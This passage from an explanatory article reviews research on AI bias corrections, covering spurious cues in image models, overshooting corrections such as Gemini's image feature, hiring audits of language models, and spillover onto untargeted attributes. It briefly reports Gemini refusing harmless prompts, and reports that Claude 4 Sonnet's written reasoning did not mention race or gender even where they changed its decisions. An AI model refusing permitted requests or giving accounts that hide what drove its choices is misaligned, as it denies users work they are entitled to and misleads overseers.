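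In a harder test with an image-recognition network, Alavi added four artificial cues, including a colored border and a tint, to photographs of cats and dogs. Each cue matched the animal 95% of the time. Without correction, the network was 99.2% accurate on similar pictures but got every picture in the worst group wrong. Removing all four cues raised accuracy in the worst group to 71%.

Accuracy on individual groups often fell in the process. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. When Alavi removed a cue that pointed to the correct answer for a group but left a misleading one, accuracy on that group fell by an average of 33 points.

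One prediction failed. Further removals should not have affected groups whose misleading cues were all gone, but those groups lost 8.5 points. The network often misjudged the animal itself, and the remaining cues had helped it classify some of those pictures correctly.

The trade-off was much better for photographs of birds, where the cues were the background and a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy by about 6 points on pictures with a misleading background. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed, 85.8% with the watermark cue removed and 98.2% with both removed. Most developers would probably accept a loss of a few points for a gain of 19 to 27 points on the worst group.

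Alavi also repeated the UrbanCars experiment. JTT reduced the drop with a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the drop with a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4. The drop with both cues misleading fell from 61.4 to 16.5. Editing both cues brought all three drops close to zero.

### Equal numbers of women and men

Developers can remove only the cues they know about. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested what happens when a collection of photographs has about as many women as men for every label. They trained models on the COCO and imSitu collections to predict the objects or activities in a picture, not anyone's gender.

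Wang and colleagues measured how much gender information the predictions contained by training a second model to guess a person's gender from the first model's outputs. They compared its accuracy with the accuracy of guesses based on the correct labels, after adding enough random errors to make the labels as inaccurate as the first model's predictions. Their measure of amplification is the difference between the two accuracies. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

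| | Guesses from correct labels | Guesses from labels with random errors | Guesses from model outputs | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but hardly changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues think the models used unlabelled features. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

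This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The amplification scores may also be too high, because the guesses of gender from the model were based on numerical scores, while those from the labels were based only on yes-or-no answers. Balancing did have some effect, since guesses from the COCO model's outputs became 7 points less accurate. Amplification stayed about the same, so the results show that other gender cues remained, but not that the models relied on them more than before.

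Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to detect gender from the model's internal representations and the model is trained to prevent it. On the original collections, this reduced amplification to 4.6 points for COCO and 6.6 for imSitu, and lowered a standard accuracy score by 1 to 2 points. Balancing had lowered the same score by 6 to 11 points because it discarded many pictures.

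### Gender and age as cues in faces

UrbanCars has no people in it, and neither do Alavi's experiments with birds, cats and dogs. The closest test with protected attributes comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*. They trained models to recognize high cheekbones in photographs of celebrities, which they selected so that gender and age each matched the label about 95% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for each group:

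| Method | Both cues match | Only age misleading | Only gender misleading | Both misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% |
| JTT | 76.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 51.9% |
| Duplicating images to balance the groups | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

The uncorrected model relied mainly on gender. Its accuracy dropped by 40 points when gender was misleading and by 9 when age was. With JTT, the gender drop shrank to 11 points and the age drop grew to 15. This looks like the same switch that JTT produced with cars, but the results varied by 5 to 11 points between runs, so the increase for age could be due to chance. JTT also made the model much less accurate when both cues matched.

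The last two methods used labels for both gender and age, and neither left a large gap for either cue. Kim and colleagues' method divides the images into four groups, according to whether each cue matches, and adjusts the groups' weights during training. But when they also considered a third cue, whether the person's mouth was slightly open, the same model's accuracy was only 70.0% on faces where all three cues were misleading.

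### What carries over to protected attributes

Alavi's rule can describe a hiring model if being qualified is the core, cue A is a bonus for men and cue B is a bonus for younger applicants. With the same saliences as before, the model hires qualified older men, with a margin of 0.4, and rejects qualified older women, with a margin of −0.8. After a correction for sex, both groups have a margin of −0.2, so the model rejects them all. The model would now pass a check for sex bias, but the gap among qualified older applicants has closed only because the men are rejected too.

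This analogy assumes the developer can tell the core from the shortcuts. That is possible for cars because the body type is the correct answer by design, but hiring labels can be biased, so what looks like the core may be biased too.

It also assumes that the attributes are independent among people with the same label, which is often untrue. If most of the older people an employer hired were men, sex and age carry some of the same information, and removing one can change the model's weight on the other, as in Khani and Liang's example.

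A developer can replace the background in an image of a car without changing the car, but can't change only the gender of a face as cleanly. When Alavi used AI-generated edits to try to stop a model from relying on gender to identify blond hair, the model's accuracy on the worst-performing group was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% without any correction.

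## Corrections that overshoot and reverse the original bias

A correction can also go wrong on the attribute it targets, by overshooting.

### How a correction passes its target

Suppose women are in 30% of a collection's pictures for some occupation, and the developer wants 50%. The odds that a picture shows a woman are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If a correction multiplies these odds by k, and p is the old share, then

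new share = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

The developer could bring the share to exactly 50% by giving each picture of a woman 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as much weight as each picture of a man.

Later, another team works on an image generator trained on these data. Relying on the original figure of 30%, the team raises the generator's odds of drawing a woman by the same factor. If the generator had learned the 50% split, it now draws women 70% of the time. Both teams calculated correctly, but the second team should have measured the generator's output first. The correct factor is the target odds divided by the current odds, which in that case was already 1.

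Several mild corrections can also overshoot, because their factors multiply. If three corrections each raise the odds by half, together they multiply the odds by 3.4, which raises the share of women from 30% to 59%.

A single correction can overshoot if a developer applies it to contexts that differ. This is what a factor of 2.33 does to four occupations:

| Women's share before | After one correction | After two corrections |
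| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |
| 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% |

The same correction is too weak for the occupation that starts at 10% women and skews the one that was already balanced. If the first three occupations have equal numbers of pictures, women's average share rises from 30% to 47%, so a developer who checked only the average would think the correction had fallen slightly short.

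Sometimes a team corrects a bias without setting a target, so nobody can tell whether it has overshot. If the team judges its work by whether women appear more often than before, it will count 70% as better than 50% and have no reason to stop there.

### DALL·E 2 and Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applies when a prompt such as "firefighter" describes a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI did not explain how the technique works, but said it acts "at the system level", which suggests a change in how the product handles prompts.

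Adding this technique to the reweighting that OpenAI had used after filtering wouldn't necessarily overshoot, because the reweighting left the unfiltered data's biases in place.

OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after it introduced the technique. The effect was clearly large, but this measure can't reveal an overshoot, because it would also be high if white men had almost disappeared from the pictures. Using the world's population as the target for every occupation also means aiming for the same share of women among firefighters as among teachers.

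Google's Gemini app is a clearer case of overshoot. In February 2024, Google launched a feature that generated pictures of people, then paused it about three weeks later because some were inaccurate or offensive. Fulgu and Capraro (2024) recount in *Surprising gender biases in GPT* that these included images of Black Nazis.

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two reasons for the feature's errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

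The tuning to show a range of people overshot because it applied one correction to different contexts. Showing a range of people makes sense for "football players", but a request for a white veterinarian or a particular historical scene needs no correction. The refusals are a separate failure rather than an overshoot, since they affected which requests got a picture.

There is no public evidence that either company's technique involved rebalanced training data. Google said only that it had "tuned" the feature, which could mean further training, hidden changes to users' prompts, or both. The two cases show how corrections can be too broad, but they give little evidence of how often reweighting or resampling overshoots.

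In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

### Language models that favor women and Black applicants

Language models are harder to assess because companies rarely disclose what they did to reduce bias. Researchers can still measure which group a model favors by showing it the same résumé under different names.

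In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that differences between the résumés could not favor either sex. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women. Stating each candidate's gender raised the rate to 58.9%. Replacing the names with neutral labels, and alternating which label stood for the woman, brought the rate to parity.

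But when the models rated one résumé at a time, women's advantage was negligible. Gender may work mostly as a tiebreaker between similar candidates. The order of the résumés mattered more than gender, since the models chose the first one 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, also found that position had a larger effect than gender in all three models it tested.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, extended the method to other decisions. Twenty models chose women 56.4% of the time for favorable outcomes such as promotions and mortgages, and 48.7% of the time for unfavorable ones such as layoffs and evictions. If the models simply rated women more highly, they should have chosen women for unfavorable outcomes much less often. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

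In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether anti-bias instructions still work when the task looks more like real hiring. They took IT résumés, varied the names to signal race and gender, and had models decide whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the results are averages over all four.

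With a simple prompt, the gap between Black and white candidates was about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever the added context produced a gap, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

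The gaps were also unstable. In the three commercial models, they vanished with instructions to reason before deciding and returned with instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top-10% test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Phrases about people from all backgrounds in Meta's description of its culture don't seem to explain the result, since removing them left the gaps about as large.

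The prompts always warned against bias, so these gaps could partly come from adding an instruction to whatever the models had learned in training. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, compared two small models with and without such instructions. Without them, Gemma 2B favored white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. Telling it not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. The same instruction made Llama 3.2 3B accept nearly everyone. An instruction can clearly make bias worse, but the score measures how much decisions differ among four racial groups, not which groups they favor, so the increase doesn't show that the bias reversed.

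In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) provide some evidence that the direction of the bias has changed over time. They matched invented applicants to about 6,000 real US job postings and had 14 models decide on each applicant separately. The 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo favored applicants with white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white applicants, and nine favored Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

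The most recent OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. OpenAI's models may have overshot and then settled near zero, but only one model represents the period before the overshoot, and the study did not test what caused the changes. Some models still favor women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored women higher than identically qualified men.

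### Asymmetries outside hiring

Fulgu and Capraro gave GPT models short sentences written in the style of a schoolchild and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. The models nearly always attributed stereotypically feminine sentences to girls, but they often attributed stereotypically masculine ones to girls too. On a scale where 0 means always following the stereotype and 1 means always going against it, GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 for the feminine sentences and 0.54 for the masculine ones. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 0.03 and 0.25.

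Fulgu and Capraro also tested GPT-4 on moral dilemmas. They asked whether it was acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4's average answer was 1.0 when the victim was a woman and 3.3 when the victim was a man. The victim's gender made little difference when they asked about torture, which is less central to debates about gender equality.

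They concluded that fine-tuning had probably emphasized the inclusion and protection of women, partly because ChatGPT sometimes cited "diversity" as a reason for its choice of writer. But a model's explanation for a choice is weak evidence of what caused the choice. When Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either. A simpler possible explanation for the writer results is that the models tend to choose a girl unless a sentence strongly suggests a boy. Sentences with no gender cues would test this.

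### Audits that find the opposite, or no clear direction

Whether models favor women depends on what they are asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The models played either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men.

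The two versions also used different wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test that separated the effect of wording from that of names, titles and pronouns, the latter accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was measurable. GPT-4o-mini is among the models that estimated higher pay for men, but in *Fragile preferences* it chose women over men 54.8% of the time. The same model can look biased in either direction, depending on the test.

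Some audits find bias against women in hiring as well. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) describes a study by Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi, who tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job ads from India. The models recommended men more often, especially for higher-paying jobs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive language in job postings lowered the scores six open models gave women, and that wording about cooperation partly reversed the effect. In *FAIRE* (2025), gender results were mixed across models and professions.

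The choice of test also affects which models appear most biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten leading models. Eight tools detected gender bias about occupations, but they ranked the models differently. The other two found almost nothing, because the models usually answered "unknown" or "equal". Training seems to have removed stereotypes from the models' direct answers more thoroughly than from their decisions.

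There is good evidence that many commercial models released since 2024 favor women when they choose between similar résumés. The evidence on race is less consistent, and neither result extends to every model or every kind of decision.

### Did a correction cause the lean?

To call any of this overshoot, someone would have to show that a model was biased in one direction and that a developer's correction reversed the bias. Most audits test only the finished model, so they can't show this.

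Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, come closest to a causal test. They compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Before post-training, the odds of choosing a woman over an identical man were only about 3% better than even. Afterwards they were about 13% better. For Black candidates compared with white ones, the figure went from about 2% to 10%. (Post-training also increased the penalty for disabled candidates, and Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found that it made models less likely to call back older ones.)

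This is strong evidence that post-training enlarges the lean, but it isn't a reversal, because the models already leaned slightly the same way. They also hardly responded to qualifications before post-training. Post-training multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5 and the weights on being female or Black by about 5, so much of the increase may have come from models learning to use the information in a résumé at all.

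Whether the result counts as a reversal also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues cite field experiments in which human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, but gave women 4% more than men. Compared with those employers, the models reverse the racial bias and exaggerate an existing preference for women.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed one open model, OLMo 3, through each stage of post-training. The model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the original model's after training on example conversations, 2.8 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning.

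The factor of 2.3 matches the worked example by coincidence, and it came on top of an existing lean toward women. In nearly every occupation that Gadhia and colleagues checked, the original model's outputs already had a larger share of women than the US workforce. Stereotypes remained, though, and carpenters were still overwhelmingly male. Some of the first increase could also be due to the prompts, because the original model was given a story to continue while the later versions were given instructions.

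Counts of women and men in the fine-tuning data don't explain the shift. Feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly about men. If a correction caused the shift, it probably did so through what the model learned from the examples about how to treat people.

There are several other explanations to rule out:

- The lean could come from the original training text. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 portrayed women slightly more favorably than men when the prompt stated their gender. Giving original models enough worked examples to do the hiring task properly would show whether they already favor women.
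- Post-training could teach models to give answers that people approve of, without any deliberate correction for gender. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) suggests that this may affect responses when a prompt states someone's demographic group explicitly. The lean should then weaken with subtler cues. In Rozado's study of favorable outcomes, removing the gender field did lower women's share, from 56.4% to 54.1%. But Karvonen and Marks found gaps favoring candidates whose résumés only hinted at race, through an affiliation with a historically Black college.
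- Models could infer that a woman or a Black candidate had to overcome more to earn the same qualifications. Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models gave these candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, and penalized them more when a résumé listed no work experience. That fits this explanation, but a correction could have taught the models to reason this way.

Post-training may change less than the hiring results imply. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised the level of expertise in models' answers but left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged.

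A direct test would train two versions of the same original model, one of them without the examples about fairness and discrimination. OLMo 3 would be a good candidate because its training data are public. Wang and colleagues classified the roughly 110,000 safety examples in its fine-tuning data and found that 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race, so researchers would know roughly where to look. If the lean toward women shrank without these examples, the correction would be at least partly responsible. It would be a true overshoot only if the version trained without them favored men.

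## Measured effects on attributes the correction did not target

Researchers test how often spillover happens by correcting the bias on one attribute and comparing the bias on the others before and after. In some experiments, bias on another attribute roughly doubled, and in others it fell.

### Eleven methods on five data sets

Chen and colleagues tested 11 correction methods on five tabular data sets. One covers income, one reoffending, one credit card defaults, and two health care use. The protected attributes are sex and age in the credit card data, and sex and race in the rest. For each data set, they corrected for one attribute at a time and measured the gap on the other, which makes ten tasks.

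For each task they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They used SPD, EOD and a third metric, the average odds difference (AOD), which averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. That gave 120 scenarios for each method, and they ran each one 20 times with new random training and test splits. The table shows how often the gap on the untargeted attribute grew, and how often it grew with what they call a significantly large effect.

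| Method | What it changes | Gap grew | Grew with a large effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-SMOTE | Training data | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject-option classification | Predictions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Training procedure | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Prejudice remover | Training procedure | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training procedure | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Disparate impact remover | Training data | 54.2% | 1.7% |
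| FairMask | Protected attribute in new records | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighting | Training data | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Predictions | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| MAAT | Combines several models | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds | Predictions | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

Even if a method had no effect on the untargeted attribute, the gap would seem to grow in about half of the scenarios, because averages of 20 runs almost never come out exactly equal. The average of 57.5% is therefore only about 7.5 points above what chance would produce. Reweighting, at 49.2%, looks just like a method with no systematic effect.

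The last column is more informative. To count as large, an effect had to be statistically significant and have a Cliff's delta of at least 0.428. Cliff's delta compares every corrected run with every uncorrected run, and a value of 0.428 means the corrected run had the bigger gap in about 71% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce a large effect in roughly 1% of scenarios, so the average of 29.1% is clear evidence of spillover. For reweighting, the 2.5% is three scenarios out of 120.

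A "large" effect here means one that appears consistently across runs. A gap that grew from 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points in nearly every run would qualify, so the table shows how reliably each method made things worse but not by how much.

Reweighting may look harmless here partly because the protected attributes were almost unrelated, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.10. The correlation is about −0.2 in the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, where balancing skin tone lowered the share of women by 7.5 points, and 0.6 in the example where closing a race gap opened a 15-point sex gap. The 2.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that reweighting would be harmless in data more like those examples.

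Fair-SMOTE balances the label as well as the attribute, and balancing the label is the more likely cause of its result. In four of the five data sets, the rarer label applies to only 17% to 24% of people. Training on equal numbers of both labels makes a model predict the rarer one more often, which tends to widen gaps in percentage points, as it did when SMOTE balanced the income labels in Adult. Chen and colleagues say that balancing the data for one attribute can make it less balanced for others, but that effect should be small here because the attributes are only weakly correlated.

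Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. The three methods that did the most harm to the untargeted attribute were Fair-SMOTE, reject-option classification and the meta fair classifier. Each raised recall by 8% to 9% and lowered precision by about the same amount, with both figures averaged over the two labels. No other method raised recall by more than 1%. Recall usually rises and precision falls when a model starts predicting a rare label more often. Much of the harm might have occurred whichever attribute the methods had targeted, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

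### How changing uncertain decisions can widen another gap

Reject-option classification changes a model's least certain decisions, not its training data. To correct for sex bias, it approves women and rejects men when their scores are close to the cutoff.

Chen and colleagues point out that the uncertain cases are often people who are privileged on one attribute and unprivileged on the other. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups. Among the uncertain cases are 20 white women whom the model narrowly rejects and 20 non-white men whom it narrowly approves. The correction reverses all 40 decisions:

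| | Approved before | Approved after correcting for sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 70 | 70 |
| White women | 50 | 70 |
| Non-white men | 50 | 30 |
| Non-white women | 30 | 30 |

The approval rate is now 50% for both sexes, but the gap between white and non-white applicants has grown from 20 to 40 percentage points. Sex and race are unrelated among these applicants. The racial gap grew because of which applicants were close to the cutoff. Non-white women, the worst-off subgroup, gained nothing because none of them were close enough. In real data, some people from every subgroup would be near the cutoff.

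Rebalancing the data doesn't single out borderline cases in this way unless the developer chooses to. Kamiran and Calders' option of copying or dropping borderline examples could do so, as could their method of switching the labels of borderline people.

Targeting both attributes at once worked much better for some methods than for others. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the best-off and worst-off subgroups. Reweighting reduced this gap in 90% of scenarios, usually with a large effect. MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute, reduced it in 98%, and reject-option classification in only 7%. The average loss of accuracy was nearly the same for two attributes (2.4%) as for one (2.1%), but the average loss in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.8% for one attribute to 1.7% for two.

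### Does overlap between the attributes predict the harm?

If everyone privileged on sex were also privileged on race, correcting one gap would correct the other. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where the privileged groups overlapped more. Across their ten tasks, the correlation between overlap and the frequency of harm was −0.640, which was only just statistically significant.

That is weak support for a reasonable idea. The ten tasks come from five data sets, and the two tasks in each data set have the same overlap, so the ten tasks aren't independent observations. Averaging the two tasks in each data set leaves five points with a correlation of −0.5, which chance could easily produce.

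The results also vary for reasons other than the overlap between sex and race. The two health care data sets come from the 2015 and 2016 rounds of the same survey, and sex and race overlap to almost the same degree in both. Yet correcting for sex widened the race gap in 74% of scenarios in the 2015 data and 48% in the 2016 data.

### Methods with small side effects

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, ran a similar comparison on the same five data sets with six kinds of model. They introduced a method called correlation tuning and tested two versions of it against five existing methods. The table shows the average change in the size of each gap, relative to its original size:

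| Method | SPD, targeted | SPD, untargeted | AOD, untargeted | EOD, untargeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-SMOTE | +3.6% | +97.2% | +92.7% | +49.6% |
| FairGenerate | −10.6% | +110.5% | +95.5% | +37.5% |
| LTDD | −29.2% | −1.5% | −0.2% | −0.9% |
| FairMask | −24.4% | −0.8% | +3.5% | +2.6% |
| MirrorFair | −50.9% | −1.5% | −1.0% | −3.9% |
| Correlation tuning, fixed | −57.4% | −0.9% | +0.1% | −0.2% |
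| Correlation tuning, optimized | −46.9% | −0.4% | +0.3% | +0.1% |

The two methods that generate new examples, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, roughly doubled the SPD on the untargeted attribute. None of the other methods changed any average on that attribute by more than 4%, even when they halved the gap they targeted.

Correlation tuning edits only the column for the targeted attribute. It picks people at random from the privileged group who have the favorable label, and records them as members of the unprivileged group. The number to change is

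k = (n₁₁ × n₀₀ − n₁₀ × n₀₁) / (n₁₀ + n₀₀)

The first subscript is 1 for the privileged group and the second is 1 for the favorable label, so n₁₀ is the number of privileged people with the unfavorable label.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, race 1 has 320 positive and 180 negative labels, and race 0 has 200 and 300. The formula gives k = (320 × 300 − 180 × 200) / 480 = 125. After the developer changes the recorded race of 125 people with positive labels from 1 to 0, both recorded races have a positive rate of 52%. Kamiran and Calders' weights also gave both races a rate of 52%, but they lowered the rate for women to 44% and raised the rate for men to 60%. Correlation tuning leaves both sexes at 52% because it doesn't change anyone's sex, label or weight.

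FairMask and MirrorFair also operate by changing the values in the targeted attribute's column, which probably explains why they have so little effect on other attributes. FairMask replaces the recorded attribute in new records with a value predicted from the other columns. MirrorFair trains a second model on data with the attribute flipped and combines the two models' predictions.

The edited records are false, and Xiao and colleagues advise using them only to train a model. Correlation tuning changes only the race column, so it would have no effect on a model trained without that column. Other columns that stand in for race can still carry the original bias. The optimized version tries to offset them by searching for the number of changes that best balances fairness and accuracy on several metrics.

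The small averages may also hide larger effects, because increases and decreases can cancel out. A method that widened the race gap in one data set and narrowed it in another could average close to zero. FairMask's average changes are small here, for example, but it did consistent harm in 18% of Chen and colleagues' scenarios.

The very large percentages can also mislead, because scenarios with tiny gaps can dominate an average of relative changes. An increase from 2 points to 6, for example, counts as 200%. Fair-SMOTE reduced the SPD on the targeted attribute by an average of 1.7 percentage points, yet its average relative change was an increase of 3.6%. Fair-SMOTE's harm to the untargeted attribute is still fairly well established, since both studies found it using different measures.

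### Predicting spillover in image generators

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, tested whether correcting one bias worsened others in pictures of people in 26 occupations. They applied ITI-GEN, a popular correction method, to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and corrected eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing, emotion and the setting of the picture. The correction usually reduced the bias it targeted, but it made another bias worse in just over 29% of cases, some of which could be noise.

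They also proposed a way to predict the side effects before correcting anything:

1. Generate 48 pictures from the ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of an athlete", and 48 from each version that names a group, such as a South Asian athlete.
2. Use a second model to label the gender, age and other attributes of the person in each picture.
3. Pool the pictures from the versions for one attribute in equal numbers, as if the developer had balanced that attribute.
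4. Compare the pooled pictures with the ordinary ones, and measure which set is closer to a target such as an even split.

This applies the marginal-shift rule to a generator. The pictures from each version of the prompt give the proportions P(b | a), and pooling the pictures equally sets the new shares q(a).

The result is a score between −1 and 1, where negative values mean harm. Balancing the ethnicity of athletes scored −0.40 on gender in one case, because the generator drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. For an attribute with two values, that is like moving 20 percentage points further from an even split. Putting librarians in informal clothes had the helpful side effect of making their expressions more varied, with a score of 0.31.

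Across occupations, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results of correction with ITI-GEN. They can help a developer decide what to check, but they don't replace measuring the corrected model. The predictions also depend on correct labels. When Shukla and colleagues deliberately changed 5% of the labels, the scores changed by about 10%.

The choice of target matters even more. For one generator, correcting clothing in pictures of computer programmers gave a score of +0.88 on clothing itself when the target was an even split. The score fell to −0.79 when Shukla and colleagues took the target from 48 real photographs of programmers, who mostly dressed informally.

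### Training language models on gender questions

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested whether training a language model to be fairer on gender affects other attributes. It used BBQ, a collection of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "not answerable". The clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man. Other versions reverse such details.

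Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each were trained on 3,847 of the gender questions using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred answer was always the correct one.

Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5. The ambiguous questions gave more mixed results. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

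| | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, questions not used in training | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

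Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models, including from 58% to 43% in Llama. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would have missed this, because accuracy on the clear questions about appearance rose by 25, 20 and 9 points. Most of the other changes were improvements, so the table is better evidence of harm on this one attribute than of general damage.

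The opposite changes in accuracy on appearance suggest that the models became more willing to pick a person, which helps when the question contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy on race, age and nationality improved for both kinds of question. But it raises doubts about calling the result bias, because accuracy alone does not show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes. A model that picked the heavier and the thinner person equally often would lose accuracy without favoring either.

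Some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than greater fairness. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and training largely fixed this. Better formatting could account for up to 9 of the 25 points on the clear questions about appearance. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about content from what they learned about format, because the training and test questions came from the same collection. Training another copy on neutral multiple-choice questions would help separate the two.

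The statistics for Qwen also contain mistakes. One p-value is 1.611, although a probability can't exceed 1. Paraschou and colleagues report a 13.7-point rise on ambiguous questions about transgender people, but their other figures imply a rise of only 0.7 points. The figures for physical appearance are consistent with one another. Qwen's 2.4-point drop in that category is a net loss of 19 questions out of 788.

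### Edits, steering and prompts

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four techniques to ten models, targeting race, gender, religion or profession each time, and measured each of the 160 interventions on all four attributes. Only 20.6% of the interventions significantly improved the score on the targeted attribute, and 31.5% of the evaluations on untargeted attributes showed a significant decline.

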